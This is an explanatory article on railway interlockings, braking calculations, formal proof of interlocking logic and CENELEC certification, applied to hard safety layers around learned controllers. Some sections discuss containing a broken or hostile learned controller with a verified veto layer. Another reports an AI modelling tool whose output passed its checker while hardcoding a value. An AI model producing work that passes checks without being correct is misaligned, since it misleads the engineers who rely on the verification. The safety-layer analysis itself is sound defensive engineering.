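# Hard safety interlocks around learned controllers in critical infrastructure

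## What does a railway interlocking do, and what would one around a learned controller do?

A railway interlocking is the system at a station or junction that allows a signal to clear (change from stop to proceed), or points to move, only when fixed safety conditions hold. Points are the movable rails that send a train one way or another. The system gets its name because each signal interlocks with the points ahead of it and with the signals of every conflicting path. Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, date the first mechanical interlockings to 1843, the first relay-based ones to 1929 and the first computer-based ones to 1978. The task has changed very little over that time, although the hardware is completely different.

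Railways need such a system because trains take a long distance to stop. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) puts the friction between steel wheel and steel rail at about an eighth of what road traffic gets, which makes braking distances much longer than a driver can see. The system therefore has to establish that the path is safe before a train enters it. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reduces the aims of all signalling to two: trains must not collide with each other or with road vehicles at a level crossing, and points must not move under a train and derail it.

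An interlocking applies the same checks whether a request comes from a person, a timetable program or an AI system. It does no planning, and its checks don't depend on which train should go first or how much delay a decision will cause. This makes it a natural model for a layer that would keep an AI controller within safe limits.

### One train through a junction

Pachl works through a small layout in which a single-track branch diverges from a double line, with five sets of points and twelve possible routes. A route is a stretch of track from one signal to the next that the interlocking reserves and locks for one train. Suppose a train arrives on one of the main tracks and has to cross the other to reach the branch.

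The signaller requests the route. Transport for NSW's *Signalling Control Systems* (2011), a specification for railways in New South Wales, requires pressing one button at the route's entrance and another at its exit. A program can also send the request automatically. Either way, the request only names the route and does not directly control individual motors or lamps.

The interlocking then checks the request against what Pachl calls the route control table. For this train, the table requires two sets of points in the normal position and three in the reverse position, and it locks out all eleven other routes while the train has the junction. A train running straight along the same main track locks out only seven, which leaves four free for other traffic. Two trains running head-on along one track need the same points in the same positions, so the point settings can't rule out that conflict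 and the table has to list it separately. If a conflicting route is already in place, the New South Wales specification makes the new one "impossible to call", and the signaller has to try again once the conflict has gone.

If nothing conflicts, the interlocking drives the points to the required positions. The equipment must then detect that the points have arrived, and a mechanical lock must hold the blades so they cannot shift under the wheels. From then on, the interlocking's logic also blocks any further command to move them.

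The interlocking next needs evidence that the track is empty. A common device for this is the track circuit, in which a source feeds current into the rails at one end of a section and a detector picks it up at the other. The axles of any train in the section short-circuit the two rails, so the detector receives no current. The interlocking also has to guard against vehicles that might run in from a side track, for instance by setting other points to turn them away. On many railways it also reserves a length of track beyond the next signal, called the overlap, in case the driver brakes a little late.

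The signal clears only at this point. The signaller can still change it back to stop, but if a train is already close, the points stay locked because the driver may not be able to stop in time. Many railways keep them locked for a fixed time; others require the signaller to check that the train has stopped.

As the train moves through the junction, the interlocking releases the sections behind it so that other trains can use them before the first has left. It releases each section only after it has released the one before.

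A computer-based interlocking does all of this in a loop. Iliasov and colleagues describe the loop used in Solid State Interlocking, the most common computer-based type on British main lines. The program reads the state of the trackside equipment, computes the responses, sends out the commands and starts again. Every installation uses the same hardware and core program, with its own configuration data for the site's rules and layout.

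### The layers of train control

The interlocking sits below traffic management and above the systems on the train. Traffic management, which may be a signaller, a dispatcher or a computer, decides the order and paths of trains. Once the interlocking has locked a route, the signalling system can give the train a movement authority, which is permission to travel up to a stated place. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train that is about to exceed its permitted speed or distance. A driver or automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within the limits that ATP enforces. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a standard form of ATP that also shows the limits in the cab.

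The layer above the interlocking can only make requests. Ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025), in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, describe automatic train supervision, the computerised form of traffic management, as a system that typically acts by issuing route requests to an interlocking. Many of its tasks do not count as safety-critical because other subsystems provide the protection, though they note exceptions, such as launching a rescue when something has gone wrong. A badly chosen series of requests can still cause a deadlock, in which each train waits for track that another one holds, but this delays passengers rather than causing a collision.

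On board the train, automatic train protection (ATP) likewise overrides automatic train operation (ATO) or a human driver if either commands a speed above the limit. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) defines a point beyond which the equipment will "bypass the human in charge" and apply the emergency brake.

Railways deliberately provide one way to bypass the interlocking. When equipment fails, staff can authorise a train to pass a signal at stop, following set procedures and taking responsibility for the decision. This is one form of degraded mode, which means operating with reduced equipment or by human procedure. Safety then depends on how well staff carry out the checks they have taken over from the interlocking.

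### Failing safe

All of this equipment will eventually fail, and signal engineers design it so that most failures stop trains. They can do this because having all trains stopped is a safe state for a railway, meaning a condition the system can enter at any time and stay in without danger.

The track circuit is the classic example of fail-safe design. It registers a section of track as empty only while current flows through it. If a wire breaks or the power supply fails, the current stops and the section registers as occupied, even if no train is there. This halts traffic unnecessarily, which is expensive, but the error is on the safe side. Signals that protect points likewise stay at stop by default and clear only when the route is locked.

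A wrong-side failure, by contrast, leaves the system less safe. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, defines it as "something which fails in an unsafe condition". Even a track circuit can fail this way. Pachl points out that axles may not make good electrical contact with heavily rusted rails, so a section with a train in it can read as empty. The circuit's fail-safe design covers broken wires but not rust, so most railways have a rule for this, typically one that requires at least one train a day over each section to keep the rails clean. If a day passes without a train, the next one has to proceed on sight unless staff can check the section by other means.

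Clapham Junction in 1988 is the standard British example of what a wrong-side failure can do. A loose wire left over from resignalling work touched other circuitry, a signal that should have shown stop showed proceed, and 35 people died in the collision (UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Summary of learning*, 2023). Britain's rail safety regulator, ORR (2025), treats wrong-side signalling failures as possible precursors to catastrophe and expects railway businesses to find the root cause of each one.

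How much effort engineers put into preventing them depends on how dependable the safety function must be. They grade this by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

### The stopping distance

ATP has to apply the brake while there is still room to stop, so everything rests on one calculation. In its simplest form the distance a train needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time before the brakes take hold, and b the assured braking, meaning the deceleration that the train can be relied on to achieve. During the reaction time the train carries on at full speed and covers v·t. After that it slows at the rate b, which takes a further v²/(2b).

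At 40 m/s (144 km/h), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and assured braking of 0.8 m/s², a train travels 80 m before braking begins and 1,600/1.6 = 1,000 m while braking. It needs 1,080 m to stop, so it is going too fast if its movement authority ends closer than that.

ATP can also use the rule in the other direction, to find the highest speed allowed when a distance D remains:

v = √(b²t² + 2bD) − b·t

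With 500 m left and the same t and b, the permitted speed is about 26.7 m/s, or 96 km/h. It falls as the train approaches the end of its authority, regardless of what the driver or the ATO commands.

The least reliable term is b, the train's deceleration. If the rails are slippery and the train manages only 0.4 m/s² where the calculation assumed 0.8, the stopping distance rises from 1,080 m to 2,080 m. ETCS therefore multiplies the nominal deceleration by two factors, one for the scatter in brake performance on dry rails and another for the loss of grip on wet ones. In the European Railway Agency's example of a high-speed train, the two factors together reduce the deceleration to a little over 70 per cent of nominal. The dry-rail factor is set so that, on dry rails, only one emergency stop in a billion should be weaker than it allows for.

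Real distances are longer than the simple formula gives. For a three-coach passenger train travelling at 160 km/h on a slight downhill slope, the agency calculates 2,107 m from the first prompt to the driver to the stopping point. The train covers 578 m of this during the 13 seconds in which the driver can still act before the equipment does. The rest is the braking itself, plus allowances for error in the measured speed, the time the brakes take to build up, the slope and wet rails. For a high-speed train at 300 km/h, the total is 7,513 m.

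The agency also separates the reliability of the brake command from that of the brake itself. ETCS is responsible for commanding the brake in time, but whether the brake then delivers b depends on the train and the rails. An ATP computer that works correctly can still command the brake too late if its value of b is wrong.

### Where a learned controller would sit

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or by trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. Its designers choose what to reward, and training finds behaviour that earns the reward. The controller can make better decisions than anyone knew how to write rules for. But it has no written rules to inspect, and good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations.

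Dispatching is one obvious use for such a controller on a railway, and Germany's rail sector is building one. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System* describes a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions in a simulated railway and adjusts itself towards those that score well. The prototypes so far cover a small section of the network. The programme plans the first operational use in Stuttgart from 2029, where the system will control trains on the main suburban line through ATO, on top of a digital interlocking and ETCS. The learned controller replaces the dispatcher, while the layers that permit and enforce train movements stay in place.

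A second place is driving, where a learned ATO could choose when to accelerate and coast to save energy, while ATP could still brake the train. The third is outside railways. Power stations, water works and cooling systems also have controllers that adjust pumps, valves and set points, and many have a separate protection system that shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit. Here a safety layer means any separate component, in any industry, that can veto or replace a controller's commands or take over from the controller.

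If every command from a learned controller must pass through a small, verified safety layer, which harms does that layer prevent no matter what the controller does, and under what conditions?

Call the set of safe situations S. If the system starts in S, and the layer lets through only commands that keep it in S, then it stays in S whatever commands the controller sends, even if the controller is broken, badly trained or hostile. This argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers can check a route control table without understanding a neural network.

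But it excludes only what the rules behind S describe. Iliasov and colleagues consider it almost hopeless to verify the absence of collisions and derailments in the strictest sense, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and signalling cannot fully protect some ordinary movements, such as coupling two trains. Engineers instead check an interlocking against detailed signalling principles, which experts have drawn up to keep the risk acceptable. Those principles do not cover delay, wasted energy or stranded passengers.

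The conditions are easier to list than to meet:

- Every command that could cause the harm has to go through the layer, with no side channel and no routine override.
- The layer's picture of the world has to be right. An interlocking that reads an occupied section as empty will apply its rules perfectly to a railway that does not exist.
- The rules and the configuration data have to be correct for the site.
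- Physical assumptions such as b have to hold on the day.
- The layer's own equipment has to work, or else fail on the safe side.
- A safe state has to exist, and the layer has to be able to reach it in time from wherever the controller has taken the system.

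## How is an interlocking proved safe?

Engineers have traditionally checked an interlocking's configuration data by testing it. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes the Belgian routine. The person who wrote the data tests that each command works, an independent tester tries every condition that should affect a command, and the engineer in charge reviews the result. This finds a missing condition on a single route fairly easily, but it is much worse at finding errors that appear only when several commands and trains interact, because there are far too many combinations to try. A proof can cover all of them, and for a small enough junction it fits on a page.

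### A junction small enough to prove by hand

Suppose two lines merge at one set of points, and the points lie in a single track section. Route A starts at signal A and needs the points normal. Route B starts at signal B and needs them reverse. Both routes run through the same section, so they conflict.

Six variables describe the junction, each with two possible values. Each signal is at stop or clear, each route has a lock that is on or off, the points are normal or reverse, and the section is empty or occupied. At the start both signals are at stop, both locks are off, the points are normal and the section is empty. Four updates can then change the state for route A:

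| Update | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lock A | both locks off, section empty | lock A on, points to normal |
| Clear A | lock A on, points normal, section empty | signal A clear |
| Enter A | signal A clear | section occupied, signal A back to stop |
| Release A | lock A on, signal A at stop, section occupied | section empty, lock A off |

Route B has the same four updates, but with the points in the reverse position. Real points take seconds to move, and a real interlocking releases a section only after the train has left it, but the argument is the same.

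The obvious property to prove is that signals A and B are never both clear. This is an invariant if it is true at the start and stays true after every change. Engineers usually prove it by induction. They check that it holds at the start, then show for each update that if the invariant holds beforehand and the update is allowed, the invariant still holds afterwards. Each of these checks is called a proof obligation, and proving it is called "discharging" it.

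The induction fails here for a state in which signal A is clear, lock A is off, lock B is on, the points are reverse and the section is empty. Only one signal is clear, so the invariant holds. But the table allows Clear B, which makes both signals clear.

The junction is not actually unsafe. It can never get into that state from the start, because signal A clears only when lock A is on. The trouble is that the invariant leaves out the locks, so the induction has to allow for states that cannot occur. An invariant that is true but cannot carry itself from one state to the next is not inductive. The remedy is to strengthen it by adding what the locks do:

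1. If signal A is clear, lock A is on.
2. If signal B is clear, lock B is on.
3. Locks A and B are never both on.

If both signals were clear, both locks would be on, which the third statement rules out. So the three statements together imply the original one.

For Clear B, the update that caused the trouble, the proof starts from a state where all three statements hold and the update is allowed, which means lock B is on. The update changes only signal B. Statements 1 and 3 don't mention signal B, so they still hold. Statement 2 holds because lock B is on, which completes the proof for Clear B. The three statements also rule out the awkward state: since lock B is on, lock A must be off, so signal A must be at stop. The proofs for the other seven updates are just as short. For instance, Lock A preserves statement 3 because it is allowed only when both locks are off.

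Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024), in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, set out to prove that two incompatible routes are never active together in a simplified version of logic for Italian stations. This property was not inductive either. An automatic tool took under a second to find the missing statement, that no active route uses a free track section. Their proof holds for a station with any number of routes and sections.

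### Deleting one check

Now delete "section empty" from Clear A and Clear B. The proof above still goes through, because it never used that condition. The signals are still never both clear, but the junction has become dangerous:

1. Lock A turns on the lock and sets the points.
2. Clear A clears the signal.
3. A train enters. Signal A goes back to stop, and lock A stays on.
4. Clear A runs again. The lock is on and the points are normal, so the signal clears with a train still in the section.
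5. A second train enters and can run into the first.

This sequence violates a different property, that no signal is clear while the section is occupied. With the check in place, that property and the three statements about locks together form an inductive invariant. Without the check, a verification tool would return the first four steps as a counterexample trace, but only if somebody had asked it to verify that property.

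Busard and colleagues planted errors of this kind in a model of Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. When they left out the locking of one stretch of track, the tool found a collision between trains running in opposite directions. When they gave a set of points the wrong lock, it found a case where the points moved under a train.

A trace like this is much more useful to an engineer than knowing only that a proof has failed. In *Formal Analysis of a Railway Signaling Block Designed in AIDA*, Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues (2025) first used a general program prover to try to verify the logic that chooses signal colours. The proof failed, and manual inspection found real bugs. They corrected the logic, but the proof failed again. They then switched to a smaller model and a tool that produces traces, and found further violations. *Why does it fail?* (2026) uses a fragment of an interlocking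 as its worked example of how to explain a failed verification.

### Scaling up to a real railway

The toy junction has 2⁶ = 64 combinations of values, of which only eight can occur. The simplest model checker starts at the initial state and follows every allowed update until it finds no new states. This is easy for eight states, but each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations, and a program with 2,000 such variables has about 10⁶⁰². This growth, known as the state explosion problem, confined early model checkers to small stations.

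Bounded model checking tests whether any sequence of at most k updates leads from the start to a violation, without listing the states. It encodes the problem as one large logical formula, and a program called a SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy it. For the faulty toy junction, the solver finds a sequence of four updates that leads to a violation. If the solver finds nothing, however, a violation could still occur at step k + 1.

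The method of k-induction closes that gap. It has two parts, and a solver can handle both:

- **Base case:** the property holds in the first k states of every run from the start.
- **Induction step:** if the property holds in any k consecutive states, it holds in the next one too.

With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. A larger k helps because an impossible state often has no long sequence of permitted states leading to it. In the toy junction, "never both signals clear" fails the induction step on its own for k = 1, 2 and 3, and passes at k = 4. The longest false alarm starts with signal A clear, lock A off and a train on route B, then runs through Release B, Lock B and Clear B. No permitted state leads to that starting state, so the false alarm can't be extended to the length needed to fail at k = 4.

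Raising k doesn't work so well on real layouts. Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska (2017), in *Formal Modelling and Verification of Interlocking Systems Featuring Sequential Release*, studied the interlockings that Denmark was installing with ETCS. They tried raising k but found it impractical even for small networks, so they strengthened the invariant instead, after which k = 1 was enough. They added, for example, that every train is in one piece. Without this statement, the solver could start from a train with no front end and report a collision that could never happen.

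Their largest case was the Early Deployment Line, 55 km of railway with eight stations, 39 sets of points and 179 routes. It has about 10⁶⁵¹ possible states. The proof that no trains collide or derail in the model took about five and a half hours and 23 GB of memory. A conventional model checker, which computes all reachable states, did not finish within 24 hours on an invented network with two sets of points. Another induction tool took 148 seconds on the line's complex station at Køge, where theirs took 5,415, but it ran out of memory on the whole line.

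To keep their model simple, Vu and colleagues let any free route be requested at any moment and in any order, including sequences that no sensible signaller would send. They still proved the model safe. This matters for learned controllers because the proof holds whether the dispatcher is good, badly trained or hostile.

A large station can also be proved safe in parts, a method called compositional proof. In *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016), Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues divided the Belgian station of Braine l'Alleud, which has 32 routes, into two halves that meet at the platforms. Each platform has a pair of locks to stop trains from approaching it from both ends at once. They proved separately that each half clears a signal towards a platform only when the locks permit it. Together, the two proofs imply that opposing routes are never both clear, so no tool has to examine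 the whole station at once.

An older model checker did not finish checking the undivided station in a day, and it needed six days even with only half the routes in use. But a newer algorithm checked ten invariants on the undivided model in 80 seconds, so the problem can be manageable without splitting the station.

### SafeCap on British interlockings

Iliasov and colleagues applied the inductive method to working British interlockings with a tool called SafeCap. It reads the site's Solid State Interlocking program and track plan, splits the program into individual updates, and tries to prove that every update preserves each of 55 signalling principles. One principle is that the program may command points to a new position only when every track section over them is confirmed empty.

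A typical program has about 10,000 updates, which gives SafeCap roughly half a million obligations to prove. That is far fewer than the roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰ states the program might reach, and the number grows only in proportion to the size of the program. SafeCap fails to prove fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable obligations, and those appear as false alarms. In three projects, verification took 3, 37 and 265 seconds. The slowest covered 190 routes and 112,560 updates, and used 67 GB of memory.

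By the time of their paper the team had verified 26 interlockings from several suppliers, six as trials and 20 in live signalling projects. In the trials SafeCap consistently found known errors, some of them planted on purpose, in minutes rather than the weeks that manual checking or testing would take. The violations it reports are of four kinds:

- **Errors**, which engineers have to correct.
- **Vulnerabilities**, where something else in the program currently makes the dangerous combination impossible, but a later change to apparently unrelated data could allow it.
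- **Intentional violations**, such as letting a train couple to the front of another.
- **False positives**, where no violation exists and the stated property is too crude to show it.

Some vulnerabilities date from when processing power was scarce. To save computation, the programs often test one lock and infer that others are free because the interlocking always releases them earlier. This is safe only as long as nobody changes the order of release.

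The minutes are machine time, and a formal-methods expert may still have to adjust the proof strategy for a project, while a signalling engineer has to interpret and sort the findings. SafeCap has also not replaced the weeks of manual work. Romanovsky, Iliasov and colleagues, in *Formal verification of railway interlocking and its safety case* (February 2022), gave the same count of 26 and still described its use as advisory, alongside manual checks and tests. They were preparing a safety case for using SafeCap in place of some of those checks and tests.

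### Building software together with its proof

SafeCap checks programs that engineers have already written, whereas with the B method they develop the program and its proof together. They write an abstract specification in mathematical notation and refine it in steps until it is detailed enough to turn into code. Each step requires a proof that the more detailed version still meets the more abstract one.

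Its best-known use is on the driverless Paris Metro Line 14, where the software is ATP rather than an interlocking. Ter Beek and colleagues report over 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proof obligations. Automatic provers proved most of these, and people proved the remaining 8.1 per cent, or about 2,250, by hand. Certified tools then generated the final code. The developers relied on the proofs instead of unit testing, which would have tested individual pieces of the safety-critical code. They still tested how the parts worked together and how the whole system behaved. For the later Roissy airport shuttle, the share proved by hand fell to 3.3 per cent of 43,610 obligations.

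Siemens concluded after a similar project in New York that the total cost, including certification, was lower than with conventional development, though as the supplier it was judging its own project. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one proper cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in railways, and its result was also favourable.

Both approaches are in regular use in France. RATP, the Paris transport operator, used proof tools on the interlockings of Metro lines 1, 4, 8 and 12 after a trial on line 3bis in 2009. From 2024 to 2026 it also had a family of relay-based interlockings verified with a tool called S3. SNCF, the national railway, has been using S3 since 2023 on new interlockings from Hitachi and Thales.

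Engineers also use the B language to check configuration data. In an early test at Siemens, the checking tool found four errors in data that was known to contain three.

### What the proofs take for granted

All of these results are about a model of the railway. They carry over to the real one only if certain assumptions hold:

- **Inputs are correct.** Vu and colleagues leave failures of train detection out of their model, on the grounds that modern axle counters are far more reliable than track circuits.
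- **The wiring matches the plan.** SafeCap's results depend on each input and output being connected to the function that the program gives it. Points that the plan shows moving together must really do so.
- **The layout data match the ground.** Busard and colleagues built their train movements from the track plan and not from the interlocking's own data, so that a disagreement between the two would show up. An error in the plan itself would not. Speed data can be wrong too, as at La Milesse in France in 2019, where a high-speed train took points at 165 km/h instead of 100.
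- **Trains obey.** In the Danish model trains follow the points, never jump over a section, stop at closed signals, don't roll backwards and don't come apart. ETCS enforces some of this on board, but the interlocking proof does not cover the equipment that does so.
- **The principles are good enough.** SafeCap's signalling principles stand in for "no collision", and the case for them rests on expert review and long operating experience.

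The Danish proof rules out collisions directly, but only by counting the presence of any two trains in the same section as a collision and by excluding shunting.

Trying to prove a property of the whole system is a good way to find unwritten assumptions. The toy junction has one in the Enter A update, which lets a train enter only when signal A is clear. If trains could enter from A at any time, a train could pass signal A at stop while signal B was clear, and the obligation that no signal is clear while the section is occupied would fail. To complete the proof, the engineer has to add "trains do not pass signals at stop" as an explicit assumption. Someone then has to say what makes it true, such as ATP or driver training.

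Event-B, an extension of the B method, applies this to whole systems, including trains, equipment and staff. The engineering firm CLEARSY used it for New York's Flushing Line, where a new radio-based train control system had to work with an interlocking. CLEARSY modelled train movements, points and speed enforcement, and proved that trains would not collide, run over unlocked points or exceed their speed limits. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the work revealed critical assumptions about how the subsystems behaved and what each could rely on the others to do, which CLEARSY passed on to the people responsible. CLEARSY later reused much of the model on a second New York project with a different interlocking.

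A proof about software alone can miss such problems. When Alstom developed its metro control software in B, the proofs showed that the code met its specification, but not that the specified algorithm kept trains safe. To prove safety, engineers had to build an Event-B model linking the trains' actual positions to the protective zones that the software calculated around them.

### AI that writes models and proofs

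Large language models can now do a good part of this work. In *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a language model takes a list of requirements in ordinary language, plans the refinement steps, writes the Event-B model, and repairs the model and its proofs whenever a checking tool rejects them. It discharged 97.86 per cent of the proof obligations across 27 systems, which averaged 182 obligations each, and took about 75 minutes per system. These systems are far smaller than Line 14, but the agent automates the kind of labour that made formal methods expensive. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that language models can repair many small faults in Event-B models when given feedback from verification tools.

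Wang and colleagues also show how a model can pass its checks and still be wrong. PAT-Agent, an earlier AI tool, was asked to model a program that finds the smallest number in a list. Its model satisfied the model checker, but one value was fixed at 3, so the program worked only if the smallest number was 3. Newer AI models will make fewer such mistakes, but a checker will still pass any that don't violate the properties it checks.

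*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a railway project at CLEARSY in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafts rules that ETCS trackside data must satisfy. One rule requires two balises (transponders between the rails) in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. A solver applies the rules to the data, and human reviewers check the rules. Of the 42 rules run on a test layout with planted errors, 28 passed, seven had nothing to check, and seven reported violations, all of which matched planted errors.

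Claude also made plausible mistakes. It confused positions measured along one piece of track with positions along the whole line, and it wrote a well-formed scenario file that the simulator would not load. The tools or the reviewers caught these mistakes. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how many drafts the reviewers rejected.

They extracted 147 rules from the ETCS specifications. Of these, 43 can be checked against their track model, and they have written 22 of those so far. Checking the other 104 requires things such as a simulation of the train's onboard equipment or knowledge of operating procedures. Missing or incorrect rules let errors through, so people review the rules.

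AI reduces the work of proving an interlocking safe. Strengthening invariants, such as the statements about locks in the toy junction, used to take an expert's time to find, and Vu and colleagues had to work theirs out themselves. An AI system can propose any number of them, and nobody has to trust it, because a wrong invariant can't be proved and so does no harm.

A prover checks only the safety properties it is given. If the engineer asks just that the two signals are never both clear, the faulty toy junction passes, however good the prover is. An AI system might well help by suggesting the missing property. But no tool can check a list of properties against everything that could go wrong at a junction, so someone who knows the railway still has to judge whether the list is complete.

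Railways can spread this work over many sites. Britain's signalling principles apply to many interlockings, and the ETCS rules apply to every new line. Both are also based on nearly two centuries of experience with accidents and near misses. The designers of a safety layer for a new kind of plant would have to write most of their principles from scratch, and easier proofs would do little to reduce that work.

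## What do the certification rules demand?

A proof covers the interlocking's logic. Before a European railway puts an interlocking into service, it also needs evidence about the hardware, the site data, the people who built the system and the way staff will maintain it. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, sets out what that evidence must be in three main standards:

- EN 50126 covers the whole life of a system, from first idea to removal, and the assessment of its risks.
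- EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and their safety case, which is the documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The current edition is CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026).
- EN 50716 covers software. This is CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which replaced the older EN 50128.

Together they are the railway version of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that standards in this family prescribe a process, methods and documents, and that an independent body checks that the developer has met the requirements. Genorma's catalogue entry *EN 50716:2023* (2023) lists EN 50716 as a harmonised standard under the EU's rail interoperability directive, so regulators presume that a supplier who follows it has met the legal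 requirements it covers.

### From a hazard to a grade

The work starts with a hazard, such as a signal clearing towards an occupied section of track. Engineers assess the risk and set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest accepted frequency of dangerous failures. They then divide that rate among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard. Suppose the tolerable rate is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and that train detection, the interlocking and the link to the signal could each cause the hazard on its own. The three failure rates add up, so an equal split allows each function 10⁻⁹ per hour.

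The rate for a function determines its SIL. The second column below gives the bands from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, who are engineers at the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom. The third column converts each band into years of continuous operation.

| SIL | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and per function | One dangerous failure in about |
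|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the interlocking and speed profile control are SIL 4, while door management is SIL 3. Functions whose importance to safety falls below SIL 1 are graded Basic Integrity, which is roughly equivalent to SIL 0 in older documents.

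EN 50126 allows SILs only for electronic functions, according to a summary by NEK (2017), Norway's electrotechnical standards body. A rule that staff must check the track before sending a train past a failed signal therefore has no SIL, even if safety depends on it.

### Why testing cannot reach SIL 4

The obvious way to show that a system meets its rate is to run it and count the failures. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 99 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs that chance to be at most 1 per cent:

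t = ln(100)/λ ≈ 4.6/λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this comes to 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a dangerous failure. Demonstrating even the loosest rate in the SIL 4 band would take 52,500 years. A thousand identical units would have to run around the clock for 525 years to demonstrate the stricter rate. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion hours, and after a change to the software, it is doubtful whether any of the earlier hours still count.

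Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot feasibly establish such rates for any life-critical software. They also found that models that extrapolate from how quickly testers find and fix faults still require too much testing. Running two separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, and CENELEC warns that different versions too often fail on the same inputs.

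Engineers can run a learned controller through billions of simulated hours at little expense, but those hours are evidence about a real railway only if the simulator includes rusted rails, loose wires and every other rare condition that matters, at realistic frequencies. Nobody can confirm those frequencies to one in a billion hours.

Testing is more useful at lower safety integrity levels. Demonstrating the loosest SIL 1 failure rate takes 460,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred units could accumulate in about six months. EN 50716 also allows statistical evidence as part of the case for pre-existing software.

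### What CENELEC asks for instead

Hardware can wear out or break at random, but CENELEC treats every software fault as systematic, meaning that it is in the design from the start. EN 50716 therefore prescribes how developers must produce software instead of requiring them to calculate its failure rate. The required methods are stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), with one set for SIL 1 and 2 and another for SIL 3 and 4.

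Developers start from the system's requirements and break them down until they can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. They check the result at every step. The standard lists 47 documents, such as specifications, test reports and records of changes, and highly recommends all of them from SIL 1 upwards.

These rules do not require a mathematical proof. EN 50716 highly recommends formal proof for software at SIL 3 and 4, but it also approves a combination of static analysis (examining code without running it), testing, and measuring how much of the code the tests exercised. For configuration data, the approved combinations at those levels rely on testing, checklists, and reviews or inspections. A supplier can therefore certify a SIL 4 interlocking without the kind of proofs that Vu and colleagues produced for Denmark.

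CENELEC also accepts that nobody yet knows how to show that fairly complex safety software is free of faults, especially faults in its specification. A formal proof doesn't remove this limit, because it covers only the properties someone thought to specify.

### Three levels of safety case

The safety case brings all this evidence together. It defines the system, describes how the supplier managed quality and safety, and explains in a technical report why the system works correctly and what happens when parts of it fail. For an interlocking, suppliers usually divide the argument into three cases:

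1. The generic product case covers equipment that can serve many railways, such as the interlocking computer and its core software.
2. The generic application case covers a class of uses, such as that computer programmed with one country's signalling principles.
3. The specific application case covers one installation, with its own track layout, configuration data and wiring.

The division avoids much repeated work. CENELEC wants national railways to accept each other's approvals of generic products and applications, but not of individual sites. A station can use a computer that another country has approved without reassessing its processor, but someone still has to show that the data match that station's track.

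Each safety case also sets conditions for whoever uses the product next. EN 50129 calls these safety-related application conditions. An example would be "Trains do not pass signals at stop", the assumption behind the proof for the small junction. The next safety case has to show how the railway meets that condition.

A safety layer for learned controllers could follow the same pattern. A manufacturer might prepare one generic case for a layer it sells to many plants. That case can't show that the conditions the layer depends on hold at a particular plant, so each plant would need its own case to show this.

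### What independence means

CENELEC requires independence between people so that checkers don't share the designer's misunderstandings and commercial pressure doesn't sway the safety judgement. Under EN 50716, designers can't verify or validate the software at any integrity level. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator, who must agree to the software's release, can't report to the project manager.

From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor also judges whether the software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. The assessor must be organisationally independent of everyone on the project, but can work for the supplier. If the developer has used an approved combination of methods, the assessor must accept that choice and checks only whether the developer applied the methods correctly. A dangerous design fault still entered service under this arrangement on the Cambrian line in Wales.

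Software components need a different kind of independence. If one piece of software combines components of different grades, developers must by default treat them all as the highest grade. A learned controller built into the same software as SIL 4 interlocking logic would then have to meet the SIL 4 requirements too.

Developers can avoid this by showing non-interference, which means the lower-graded component cannot change the safety data or take so much processor time that the safety logic runs late. They must also show that they control the messages and hardware that the component shares with the safety logic, and that the system can reach a safe state in time if it detects interference. The software that enforces the separation must meet the highest grade.

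Putting the controller on its own computer makes this much easier, because the controller and the interlocking then share little except messages. At SIL 3 and 4, the software's external interface must be fully defined, and tests must show that the software copes with inputs outside the specification. An interlocking must therefore deal safely with any request, even a nonsensical one.

These rules concern interference only in a narrow technical sense. A controller can satisfy them all and still send valid requests in an order that causes harm the interlocking's rules don't cover.

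### The precedent of ATO over ETCS

Railways already run a lower-graded controller, ATO, alongside a SIL 4 system, ETCS. The EU added specifications for this to its signalling rules in 2023. Trackside equipment sends the train its timetable and a description of the line. The onboard ATO chooses the speed and controls the motors and brakes, while ETCS supervises it as it would a human driver. London's Thameslink has carried passengers this way since 2018.

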